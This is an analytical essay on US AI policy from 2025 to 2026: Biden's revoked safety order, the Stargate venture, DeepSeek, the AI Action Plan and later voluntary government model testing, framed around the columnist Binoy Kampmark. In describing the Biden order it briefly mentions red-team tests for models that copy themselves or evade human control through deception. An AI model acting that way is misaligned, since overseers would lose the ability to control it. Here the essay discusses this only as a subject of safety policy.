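# Binoy Kampmark on Trump's AI Policy, Stargate and the Revoked Biden Order

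## Who Binoy Kampmark is and what he has written about AI

Binoy Kampmark is an Australian academic and political columnist. He teaches at RMIT University in Melbourne and writes frequent opinion pieces, mostly about war, diplomacy and the conduct of governments. In roughly the first six months of Donald Trump's second term as US president, the administration took three steps on artificial intelligence that such a columnist would probably notice. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the order on safe and trustworthy AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023 (the Biden order). The next day, at the White House, he announced Stargate, a private data-centre venture between OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which lists more than 90 actions for the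 federal government. These steps can be read as putting the growth of the industry ahead of the safety of its products.

RMIT University's page *Binoy Kampmark* lists him as a senior lecturer in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies, where he teaches in a degree on legal and dispute studies. His research combines law, international relations and history, and often deals with refugees, terrorism, "rogue" states and undocumented people. None of the eight student projects he supervises is about AI; their subjects include private military companies, building collapses in Ghanaian cities and WikiLeaks.

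Kampmark won the University of Queensland's medal in 2001 and later went to Selwyn College, Cambridge, as a Commonwealth scholar. His early prizes were for articles in history and refugee studies. RMIT named him its Academic Media Star every year from 2010 to 2013 for his commentary on current affairs. So he is a generalist on AI. He has the background to read an executive order closely, but no record of technical work that would give special weight to his opinion on whether a particular model is dangerous.

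Kampmark's columns appear in several countries. RMIT mentions The Conversation, the Australian magazine Eureka Street, CounterPunch in the United States and Scoop in New Zealand. Green Left, an Australian socialist paper, publishes him regularly. Modern Ghana's *Binoy Kampmark* has a May 2024 piece on the US secretary of state's visit to Kyiv, and *Binoy Kampmark* in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star has four pieces, on subjects from Robert Mugabe to Gaza. *Binoy's recent articles*, in the Australian public policy journal Pearls and Irritations, lists 49 pieces, of which five name Julian Assange in the title and two are about surveillance technology.

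He also writes quickly. The Daily Star ran his column on the takeover of Gaza City on 9 August 2025, the day after, by his account, the Israeli cabinet approved it. In October 2026, Scoop posted three of his pieces in six days, on OpenAI, settler violence in the West Bank and Serbian politics.

### The columns on AI

The OpenAI piece is the only Kampmark column found from 2025 or 2026 that is plainly about AI. Scoop's *Binoy Kampmark* index lists it as "Defective Products: OpenAI, Dangerous Chatbots And Deception", dated 22 October 2026. A search that covered only part of Scoop's index found no column by him on the revocation of the Biden order, Stargate or the AI Action Plan. The charge that those acts put industry before safety therefore cannot be attributed to him, and it has to be judged by what the acts did.

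Although OpenAI is a partner in Stargate, Kampmark's column on the company doesn't establish his view of the White House's AI policy. The column came out fifteen months after the AI Action Plan, and the phrase "defective products" describes a dispute between a seller and its customers. A company can sell a bad chatbot even under a government that regulates it strictly, so criticizing the chatbot doesn't amount to criticizing the White House.

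Readers could also mistake other CounterPunch writers' arguments for Kampmark's. The site ran at least five pieces on AI or its companies between 28 September and 1 October 2026, two by Dean Baker and one each by John P. Ruehl, Rezgar Akrawi and Tom Valovic. One was titled "Artificial Intelligence: Private Ownership, Collective Risks". Kampmark's contribution that week was about RAF Fairford, a military airfield in England.

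Kampmark has also written about Trump, and tends to focus on war and diplomacy when he does. Open Forum, an Australian opinion site, published his notes on Trump's first inauguration on 22 January 2017, two days after the event. More recently, he has written for Green Left about Trump's announcement on resuming nuclear testing, and about the first advisory opinion the International Court of Justice issued after the Gaza ceasefire, which was built around Trump's 20-point plan.

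His Green Left columns that seem to date from around the start of 2025, when the revocation and Stargate were news, are about the threat to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and Australia's wait for nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact. In early August 2025, shortly after the AI Action Plan, he wrote in The Daily Star about the recognition of Palestine and about Gaza City. He may have been busy with other subjects.

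### How he argues

Kampmark writes about technology much as he writes about foreign ministers. He sets the official promise beside one embarrassing number and lets the reader compare them. When Australia retired COVIDSafe, its pandemic contact-tracing app, in 2022, he opened his column with his verdict. After its launch as the "great surveillance salvation", the app had gone through years of "tolerable incompetence" and identified two positive cases of infection. He wrote that it had "failed, in every sense of the term, to work".

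His piece from the same year on facial recognition in Australian shops starts with the retailers' wording instead. Several large retailers had used the technology on customers without their knowledge and, once caught, gave what he called a "meek assurance" that they would pause. Kampmark wrote that wrongdoers show contrition only "in the most qualified of ways". A pause also leaves a company free to start again. The same attention to wording is useful when reading any government announcement, since a promise to review something may not commit anyone to act.

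Kampmark seems suspicious of whoever holds power, including regulators, so his dislike of what companies do without rules doesn't mean he likes rules. COVIDSafe was a government project. In a later column for Green Left, he criticised the messiness of Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Writing about Haiti in *Muddled Interventions*, he mocked the idea that every crisis needs an outside rescuer, when "that deliverer is bound to make things worse". He might have regretted the loss of the Biden order or called it a fig leaf. Since either would be in character, it is better not to guess.

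His closest piece to US industrial strategy is a column about minerals. According to Green Left's summary, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, placed the country's rare earths at the disposal of American "strategic and war interests" to gain a share of a market that China dominates. The issue there is whom the deal serves. That is also a fair question about Stargate, but it is separate from whether anyone has tested the models.

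A column like these is good evidence of what the writer thought on a given day and decent evidence of which facts were already public. It can also lead a reader to a document worth opening. Short pieces usually leave out the full text of the policy, the officials' best defence of it and any attempt to work out what would have happened otherwise. The two COVIDSafe cases, for example, are a dreadful result if the government was relying on the app to find most infections, but a less dreadful one if the app was only a backstop for human contact tracers, and the figure alone doesn't show which it was. Kampmark's verdict may well be right, but a reader would need the health department's records to check it.

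### Executive orders and industrial policy

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. The president signs it without a vote in Congress, and a president can revoke it the same way. Its force comes from powers the president already has under the Constitution or a law, so it can direct a department to write guidance, run tests or use an authority that Congress has granted. It cannot create a new crime or appropriate new money.

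The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), reported that Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office through "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", an order that cancelled a long list of Biden's orders and actions. The firm added that attention would now turn to how the new administration handled specific efforts and projects. Revoking an order withdraws the instruction but does not in itself undo what agencies have already done under it. Reports they have published remain published, and staff they have hired keep their jobs unless someone decides otherwise. To find out how a revocation affected safety, one has to check which pieces of work stopped.

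Industrial policy is a government's use of money, land, permits, trade rules or purchasing to build up a chosen industry. Cash is the familiar form, and S&P Global reported that China launched a national AI investment fund with $8.2 billion of initial capital days before the Stargate announcement. The fund is a joint venture between a state-backed equity fund and a Chinese chip-investment fund. Trump offered Stargate faster access to electricity and help clearing bureaucratic procedures, but no cash, and said that he would "help a lot through emergency declarations".

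Both governments were practising industrial policy, but the American kind is harder to see. Earlier access to electricity may be worth a great deal to a data-centre company, but it doesn't appear in a budget the way an equity fund does. Someone is still worse off, perhaps another customer waiting for power, or nearby residents who would have had a say in a slower procedure.

Deregulation, which means removing binding rules or declining to make them, often accompanies industrial policy, and the two are easy to confuse. But a government can do either without the other. It could fund data centres and still require every large model to pass a safety test before release, or it could leave the industry unregulated and give it no support.

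### A test for the three acts

The charge of industry before safety is vague enough that almost any pro-business announcement could seem to confirm it. Three questions make it harder to confirm by accident:

1. What did the government do for the industry?
2. What did it do about safety?
3. Did the first come at the cost of the second?

On the industry side, help counts if a company could use it, as with a permit, a loan, a contract, a site or relief from a rule. Public praise counts for little, and so does private money that the companies had already decided to spend, even if a president announces it.

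"Safety" here has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means protection against harm from the AI systems themselves, above all by testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after release. A data centre can raise serious worries about water, noise or electricity bills, but a government that overrides them does not make any model more dangerous by doing so. The second question also has to leave open the possibility that the charge is wrong, since an administration might drop one safety measure and start another.

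The third question is the hardest. The strongest evidence would be a safety requirement that the government removed, citing the industry's speed or competitiveness. Weaker evidence would be officials granting a favour without asking for safety testing in return, when they could have. Silence about safety is weaker still, since a plan to build data centres might leave out model safety either because its drafters did not care or because the subject belonged in another document.

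Kampmark's column on Australia's $3.5 billion purchase of tanks shows how much support this last step needs. The line beneath the headline was a sour remark that it was apparently better to feed the American military machine than to act on global warming. That is a fair comment on a government's priorities, but a claim that the purchase kept Australia from acting on the climate would need some reason to think that the money, or the political effort behind it, would otherwise have gone to the climate. The AI argument needs the same kind of support, because Trump might have revoked the Biden order out of hostility to Biden or to regulation in general, with no industrial plan in view. In that case, the promotion of the industry would not be why the country lost its safety rules.

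## The revocation of Biden's AI executive order

Of the three acts, the revocation is most directly about safety. Trump cancelled an order whose title began with "safe", and three days later he signed another that described such AI policies as barriers to innovation.

### What the Biden order required

Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and covers civil rights, jobs and privacy as well as dangerous models. It mostly gave instructions to federal departments. The policy database AGORA lists it under *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* and classes it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

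The main exception was Section 4.2, which covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

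The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start demanding information from these companies. The companies had to report what they were training, how they protected it from attack, and who held the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government wrote guidance on such testing, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

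The legal basis for these demands was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for the national defence and collect information from it.

Until Commerce set a better test, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster with that minimum capacity would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so he was aiming the main threshold at the next generation of models.

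Section 4.2 required a company whose model did badly on a biological weapons test to report the result and describe what it had done about it, but the section set no passing standard and gave officials no power to stop the model's release. It also did not plainly order anyone to run tests. The interim rule covered tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none would have had little to report.

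The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write testing guidelines for red-teaming and guidelines for secure software development, and to start work on benchmarks for harmful abilities. The Energy Department had the same deadline for a plan to build tools that could check whether a model's output posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

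Biden used a different legal power for cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring them to report foreign customers training large models. According to his message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, these rules were a response to the continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In the order, Biden also told officials to work towards making some AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

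### From the party platform to the January 2025 order

The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the Biden order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump did so hours after his inauguration, as Just Security noted. *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), a news agency report carried by TechCentral, described the order as an attempt to reduce risks to consumers, workers and national security.

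The timing makes it unlikely that the new administration worked out which parts of Biden's order were doing harm before revoking it, and the review came afterwards. On 23 January, two days after the Stargate announcement, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump's order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Its text mentions safety only in the title of Biden's order.

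Trump told his advisers to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant any exemptions they could in the meantime. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The law firm Mintz, in *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025), described the week's events as the foundation of "a new deregulatory approach".

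Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025 ended its instruction to the Commerce Department to collect safety reports. The department had used the Defense Production Act to demand information from leading developers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports. It had not finalised that rule, or its proposed rule for cloud companies, when Trump took office.

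NIST had finished some of its work before the revocation, including guidance on generative AI and secure development published in July 2024, which developers could still use. The budget office replaced its two memoranda in April 2025, but agencies still had to test their own high-impact uses of AI before deploying them. This requirement protects people who deal with federal agencies, but it doesn't make developers show anyone how their newest models perform on biological weapons tests.

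Trump also did not change the Defense Production Act, which still gives a president the power that Biden used. A successor could require the reports again by executive order.

### The administration's case

In a fact sheet quoted by the law firm Davis Polk in *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*, the White House said the revocation was necessary to remove "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI" and to promote systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly criticized the Biden order in *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025) as a top-down, one-size-fits-all measure that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules in their own favor.

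"One-size-fits-all" is a poor description of section 4.2, because the threshold exempted almost every company in the industry. A start-up adapting a small model did not have to give the government a safety report. Regulatory capture is a more serious worry, but it applies better to licensing, since a large company can help design a licence that a small one may fail to get. A reporting duty that applied only to the largest developers gave them little protection from competitors.

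The better argument for revoking the order is that it might have led to more regulation. Commerce could change which models had to be reported without going back to Congress, and a fixed threshold would have covered more companies each year as computing got cheaper. Officials had also been told to consider mandatory rules for infrastructure. An investor in 2024 could reasonably have expected more regulation. But this is mostly an argument against rules that nobody had written yet, and Trump could have blocked those while keeping the reports.

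Another objection is technical. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticised the use of computing power as a proxy for risk. A small model trained on the wrong data can be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels, and better methods keep reducing the computing needed for the same abilities. Biden's team had partly conceded this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data. But the threshold's crudeness seems like a reason to write a better one, as the order had told Commerce to do.

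The January order does not name any product that the Biden order had delayed or estimate the cost of complying. The reports may well have been a nuisance, but only a few of the world's richest companies sent them, and to a single department, so they probably did not slow American AI much. Dropping them may not save the government money in the long run. Mishra warned in *AI Under Donald Trump* that weak oversight of large AI companies could leave governments with higher regulatory costs later.

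The complaint about ideology appears in the platform, the fact sheet and the January order. It has little to do with red-team results and suggests a second motive. The Biden order contained a long passage on equity and civil rights, which a Republican president might have wanted to cancel whatever the AI companies thought. O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* that Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, called the January order "backward looking". They also noted that Trump's 2019 AI order was still in force.

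### How much safety was lost

Jeannie Paterson, who directs the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Australian radio that the revocation was a statement that "the guardrails have come off". The interview appears in ADM+S Centre's *President Trump's move to dismantle AI safety measures could have global impact* (2025). Her comment fairly describes the signal Trump was sending but overstates the legal change, because the order had never stopped anyone from releasing a model.

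Companies also had their own reasons to keep testing. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House to have their models tested before release. That promise predated the Biden order and didn't depend on it. After January 2025, the leading developers continued to test their models and publish at least some of the results.

The government mainly lost the right to know what AI companies were doing. A company that reports voluntarily chooses which results to share and when to stop reporting. It also has good reasons to withhold some of what section 4.2 covered, such as how well it guards its model weights or what it plans to train next. Officials need that information to judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a dangerous model, and they would be unlikely to find it in a document written for customers.

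The federal AI Safety Institute survived under another name. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST soon after Biden signed his order, and in August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Both agreements were voluntary, so the revocation did not end them. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping "safety" from the name reflected the administration's preferences more than a change in the work, which still included testing models.

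So the revocation meets the strongest form of the test for industry before safety, though on a small scale, because Trump removed a safety requirement and gave the burden on companies as a reason. GovCIO Media reported that Biden's recent order on AI data centres was not among those Trump repealed that week. Leaving the order that helped companies build while cancelling the one that made them report suggests that hostility to Biden was not Trump's only motive. However, the data-centre order was only days old, and his staff may not have got to it yet.

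### Federal testing in late 2026

The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in the spring of 2026. In early May, the White House announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the renamed centre evaluate their models before release. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gives the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, a leading role in testing.

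Under the June order, officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to pick those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can start fixing their systems early.

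The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of these tasks resemble those in the Biden order. Trump's version is better in that it sorts models by what they can do, which answers the complaint about computing power, and offers government testers the model itself, whereas Biden had asked for the company's account of it. But it is much narrower, since the benchmark covers cyber abilities, while Biden's reports also covered biological weapons and self-replication. Because the process is classified, outsiders also can't judge whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold.

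Testing under the June order is also voluntary. The order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence or any requirement for approval before release. Trump opened the order by praising his own removal of the "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. *Trump Is Trusting Tech Companies to Self-Police AI. What Could Go Wrong?* (Abramsky, 2026) attacked this approach in October, days after Trump had hosted technology executives at the White House. The title is slightly overstated, since government testers now see some models before the public does, though only with the company's consent.

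A mandatory federal standard remains possible. In a December 2025 order (govinfo), Trump told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws, so it could weaken protection in states that already require more. In Congress, a House bill known as GAAIA would have begun to build federal oversight, but Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected it to stall before the 2026 midterm elections, with House Democrats opposed and Republican leaders sceptical. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers of the most powerful models to let the government test them.

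## The Stargate announcement

Trump announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked the Biden order, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle beside him. Within a week, a cheap Chinese AI model alarmed the venture's investors. The arguments about the venture and the model come from people other than Kampmark.

Trump called Stargate "a new American company" that would invest at least $500 billion and create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". That is about $5 million per job. Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips, and a finished one needs few people to run it, so the figure isn't a sign of waste. But Stargate is still an expensive way to create jobs, and has to be justified by the computing it would provide.

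### Who pays and who runs it

OpenAI's statement, as quoted by Just Security, named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the first shareholders. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. The statement also listed Oracle, OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm as "technology partners". A technology partner can be just a supplier, so Microsoft's inclusion doesn't mean that it invested.

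Son promised $100 billion at the start and $500 billion later. Just Security reports that he promised the full sum within five years. *The Oval Office ‘Stargate Project’ reveal was just more tech industry genuflecting* (Sullivan, 2025) gives the figure as "up to" $500 billion over four years. Spending the full $500 billion in four years would average $125 billion a year, more than the initial $100 billion.

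Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the announcement that the first site was already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Green Left's *DeepSeek exposes the soft underbelly of Trump’s tech broligarchy* (2025), which doesn't carry Kampmark's name, dates the start of building to Biden's presidency. Before Trump took office, a developer called Crusoe was already putting up the buildings, and Oracle was set to lease them, fill them with chips and sell the computing to OpenAI.

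### What the government supplied

CorpWatch's *MAGA Inc* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling Trump that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you", and Ellison adding that it would "simply be impossible". The building site in Abilene casts doubt on these claims. Sullivan called the event mainly a performance and pointed out that the venture would get no government subsidies.

Trump also did not give Stargate any federal land that day or sign a contract to buy its computing. He had already declared a national energy emergency on 20 January, telling agencies to use their emergency powers to speed up energy projects. That could help any company building a gas plant, including a data-centre company that wanted its own.

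Even this help was probably worth less in Abilene than elsewhere. Most of Texas has its own electricity grid, which is largely outside the control of federal energy regulators, and state and local officials issue most of the permits for a private site. Texas also exempts large data centres from sales tax on much of their equipment, which may save a great deal on tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Texas government, more than the federal government, seems to have been practising industrial policy in Abilene in January 2025.

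In a note quoted by Business Insider (2025), analysts at the investment bank William Blair wrote that Trump's involvement in the announcement signaled a "friendlier, more accommodative administration" that would secure energy and remove rules slowing construction. Such a signal has some value, since lenders may charge less for a project that a president has praised, and federal officials may hesitate to delay it. But nobody can measure either effect, and the companies could not have borrowed against a promise of future permits.

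The Stargate announcement was a weak example of industrial policy, since it consisted of publicity and a promise. The order on data-centre permits that Trump signed six months later was a stronger one.

### Biden's order on federal sites

Biden had already offered AI companies more than Trump offered Stargate. In an executive order of 14 January 2025, a week before he left office, he told the Defense and Energy departments to lease some of their land for new clean power plants and AI data centres on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Leasing public land to a chosen industry is industrial policy, so Washington was helping AI companies build before the administration changed.

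The two presidents differed more in what they asked of companies. Biden's order would have required companies building on federal sites to pay for construction, bring enough new clean power to match their use, and meet security standards. Some of these conditions had nothing to do with dangerous models, but good security makes a model harder to steal. The order also shows that a president could support data centres and demand something in return.

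There is no sign that Trump asked Stargate's backers for anything comparable. Just Security's account of the event includes promises about jobs, cures for disease and, from Son, the arrival of "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, but none about testing. This is odd if Son meant what he said, because someone who expects superintelligence soon has more reason than most to want the models tested.

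But this is fairly weak evidence for the charge of putting industry before safety. Trump gave the companies little that day, so he had little to bargain with. He removed no safety rule for Stargate's sake, and the revocation a day earlier would have affected the same reports whether or not anyone built in Texas. Still, the silence about testing would be easier to excuse if the administration had had a testing policy elsewhere that week.

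### Whether the money existed

Elon Musk, who was then working for Trump on cutting government spending, attacked the venture within hours. He wrote on X, his social network, that its backers didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the Texas site. Musk also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and was suing OpenAI, so he had reasons to want investors to doubt the venture.

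He may have been right about the cash in January 2025 but wrong about the project. Companies rarely have all the money for a large building programme when they announce it. They raise it site by site, much of it as debt secured on the buildings, the chips or a tenant's promise to pay rent. Financing therefore depends on whether lenders trust the tenant to pay. SoftBank did need to raise cash for its AI investments, but it had assets to sell, and in October 2025 it sold its entire Nvidia holding for $5.8 billion.

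Stargate's financing then moved away from the arrangement that Musk had criticised. Stargate became a label for several separate deals, and in the largest of them Oracle agreed to supply OpenAI with computing worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was around $13 billion. Oracle borrows and builds because OpenAI has promised to pay, and OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow several times over or investors keep giving it money. SoftBank's cash matters much less in this arrangement, and Musk's doubt about the funding is better founded when applied to OpenAI's ability to pay.

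### DeepSeek

On 20 January, a day before the Stargate announcement, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund, released R1, the model that frightened investors. R1 worked through problems at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and, by some estimates reported in Fortune (2025), cost 3% to 5% as much to develop.

The markets reacted a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Shares in the chip company Broadcom fell by more than 19%, and Oracle's also dropped. Meyer (2025) observed in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the administration appeared as surprised as the investors.

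If DeepSeek can match OpenAI with fewer and weaker chips, Stargate's $500 billion of data centres may be a very large mistake. The journalist Karen Hao, quoted by Green Left, argued that DeepSeek had exposed "huge cracks" in the American approach of building ever larger data centres, an approach she thought owed more to business than to science. On this view, Trump had endorsed the wrong plan, and one that would harm the environment.

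DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, about $5.6 million, was for the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1. It excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. The price of using R1 is more relevant to data centres, because they also run models for users after training is finished. Green Left, citing the journal Nature, put that price at about a thirtieth of o1's.

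RUSI's *DeepSeek’s Disruption* describes how Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by appealing to Jevons' paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount that people use. If each answer needs a thirtieth of the computing it did before, total demand for computing rises only if people ask for more than thirty times as many answers. Whether that happens depends on how many new uses become worthwhile at the lower price, and Nadella, whose company rents out computing, had an interest in a high estimate.

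Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, also doubted that DeepSeek threatened Nvidia or US controls on chip exports as much as many investors assumed. Events over the next few months supported his view, as Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July 2025 and OpenAI's plans grew. This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't reduce the demand for chips, but poor evidence that the spending will pay for itself, because companies afraid of falling behind might keep buying whether or not it does.

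Within industrial policy, DeepSeek may have done more damage to the export controls. The Biden administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Reihana Mohideen, an electrical engineer at the University of Melbourne, told Green Left that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to work more efficiently. That is plausible, and the Freeman Spogli Institute likewise describes DeepSeek's founder designing around a shortage of chips. But the controls didn't necessarily fail, since DeepSeek might have done even better with plenty of chips. Mohideen herself said that investment in AI remained much higher in the United States.

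DeepSeek also has a bearing on safety that the argument about share prices tended to hide. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. V3 used about 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the Biden order's main reporting threshold of 10^26, so an American company would not have had to report a similar model on the basis of computing power alone. And since DeepSeek let anyone download R1, a government could not rely on the developer to control who used it. Trump could have concluded that federal testing needed to be broader. Meyer's experts instead discussed how he would help American technology companies hit back.

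### The antitrust objection

By November 2025 Stargate also faced an antitrust argument, because some of its partners compete with each other. Nvidia and Arm both design chips, Microsoft and Oracle both rent out computing, and Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI models. A joint venture could give these rivals a reason to compete less, and could make it harder for outside companies to get chips or computing on fair terms. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, as well as investments in other companies that may substantially lessen competition.

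Stargate's defenders can reasonably answer that the venture adds computing capacity, while competition law is usually aimed more at companies that restrict supply. It also gave OpenAI an alternative to Microsoft, which had been its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. Nvidia has a strong incentive to keep selling to OpenAI's competitors, which are among its best customers.

Whether a technology partner in Stargate is a concern depends largely on its contracts. It would be one if it had a stake in OpenAI and a say in who gets scarce chips, but it is hardly a conspirator if it only sells chips at the usual price. The White House event matters because the officials who would have to investigate Stargate work for a president who has praised it as a national achievement. Holding back for that reason would be a favour to the companies at no cost to the Treasury, though there is no evidence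 that officials did so.

### Pledges and progress

By the autumn of 2025 people were asking whether Stargate had stalled. On 23 September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank responded with an event in Abilene, where they made it clear that work was continuing (Oreskovic, 2025). They announced five more American sites and put the planned investment at $400 billion. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* totalled OpenAI's agreements with these and other partners, including Nvidia, at 20 gigawatts of planned capacity.

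Those figures mostly describe planned capacity. OpenAI equated the original $500 billion with 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The partners designed the first Abilene campus for about 1.2 gigawatts, so finishing all of it would deliver roughly 12% of the pledged capacity. An aerial photograph published with Mother Jones' *How the AI oligarchy devoured America* (2026) shows eight of the campus's buildings. It proves that construction has taken place, but it can't show how many of the chips inside are running.

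The promise about jobs has fared worse. Trump said Stargate would create 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", but eight months later, in September 2025, OpenAI expected just over 25,000 on-site jobs at the new sites, most of which still had to be built. Construction workers also leave when a building is finished. The partners could reach 100,000 by counting suppliers and everyone who worked on a site at any point, but for a town deciding whether to give up tax revenue for a data centre, the number of people who will work there in ten years is more useful.

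The money is harder to judge in late 2026 because the announced totals mix cash already spent with contracts, loans and intentions. At OpenAI's own cost per gigawatt, the $100 billion that Son promised to deploy immediately would pay for 2 gigawatts, or more than one and a half campuses the size of Abilene. The campus in the photograph would use about $60 billion of that if every building were full of working chips.

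## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, six months after the Stargate announcement, the administration published the plan that Trump had asked for in the January 2025 order. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) carries three names: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. More than 10,000 interest groups had sent comments, according to *Trump’s AI strategy trades guardrails for growth in race against China*. Trump signed three executive orders the same day the plan was published, on permits for data centres, AI exports and "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

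Unlike the orders, the plan doesn't bind federal agencies. All its entries come under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and it specifies no sums of money. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described the plan's goals as "nonbinding" in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025).

No column by Kampmark on the race with China has turned up either, but he wrote about the AI companies in September 2026. *Counterfeit Righteousness* (Kampmark, 2026) opens with the researcher Jacob Coxon's charge that these firms are "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. On Scoop, Kampmark (2026) accused Anthropic and OpenAI of trying "to have it all ways" by predicting terror from their own models, proposing rules or a slowdown, and then unleashing the terror when necessary. Kampmark was attacking the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation, and the race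 Coxon described is between companies.

### The race with China

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio justified the plan by citing a race for global dominance. They wrote that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. On this view, rules slow companies down, so a country that wants to win should have few of them. Some weeks earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had attributed Washington's "scant interest in regulating AI" to fear of China, and noted that Biden shared that fear. It quoted Sacks, who defined winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning that other countries would run American models on American chips.

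America could require safety testing without losing those customers. A foreign hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model may well prefer the one that a government has tested. Testing could slow a military race, but how much depends on the rule. If the American lead were six months, a 30-day test before release would use up at most a sixth of it, and less if the developer kept training its next model during the test. Requiring developers to report test results, as the Biden order did, would use up almost none of the lead.

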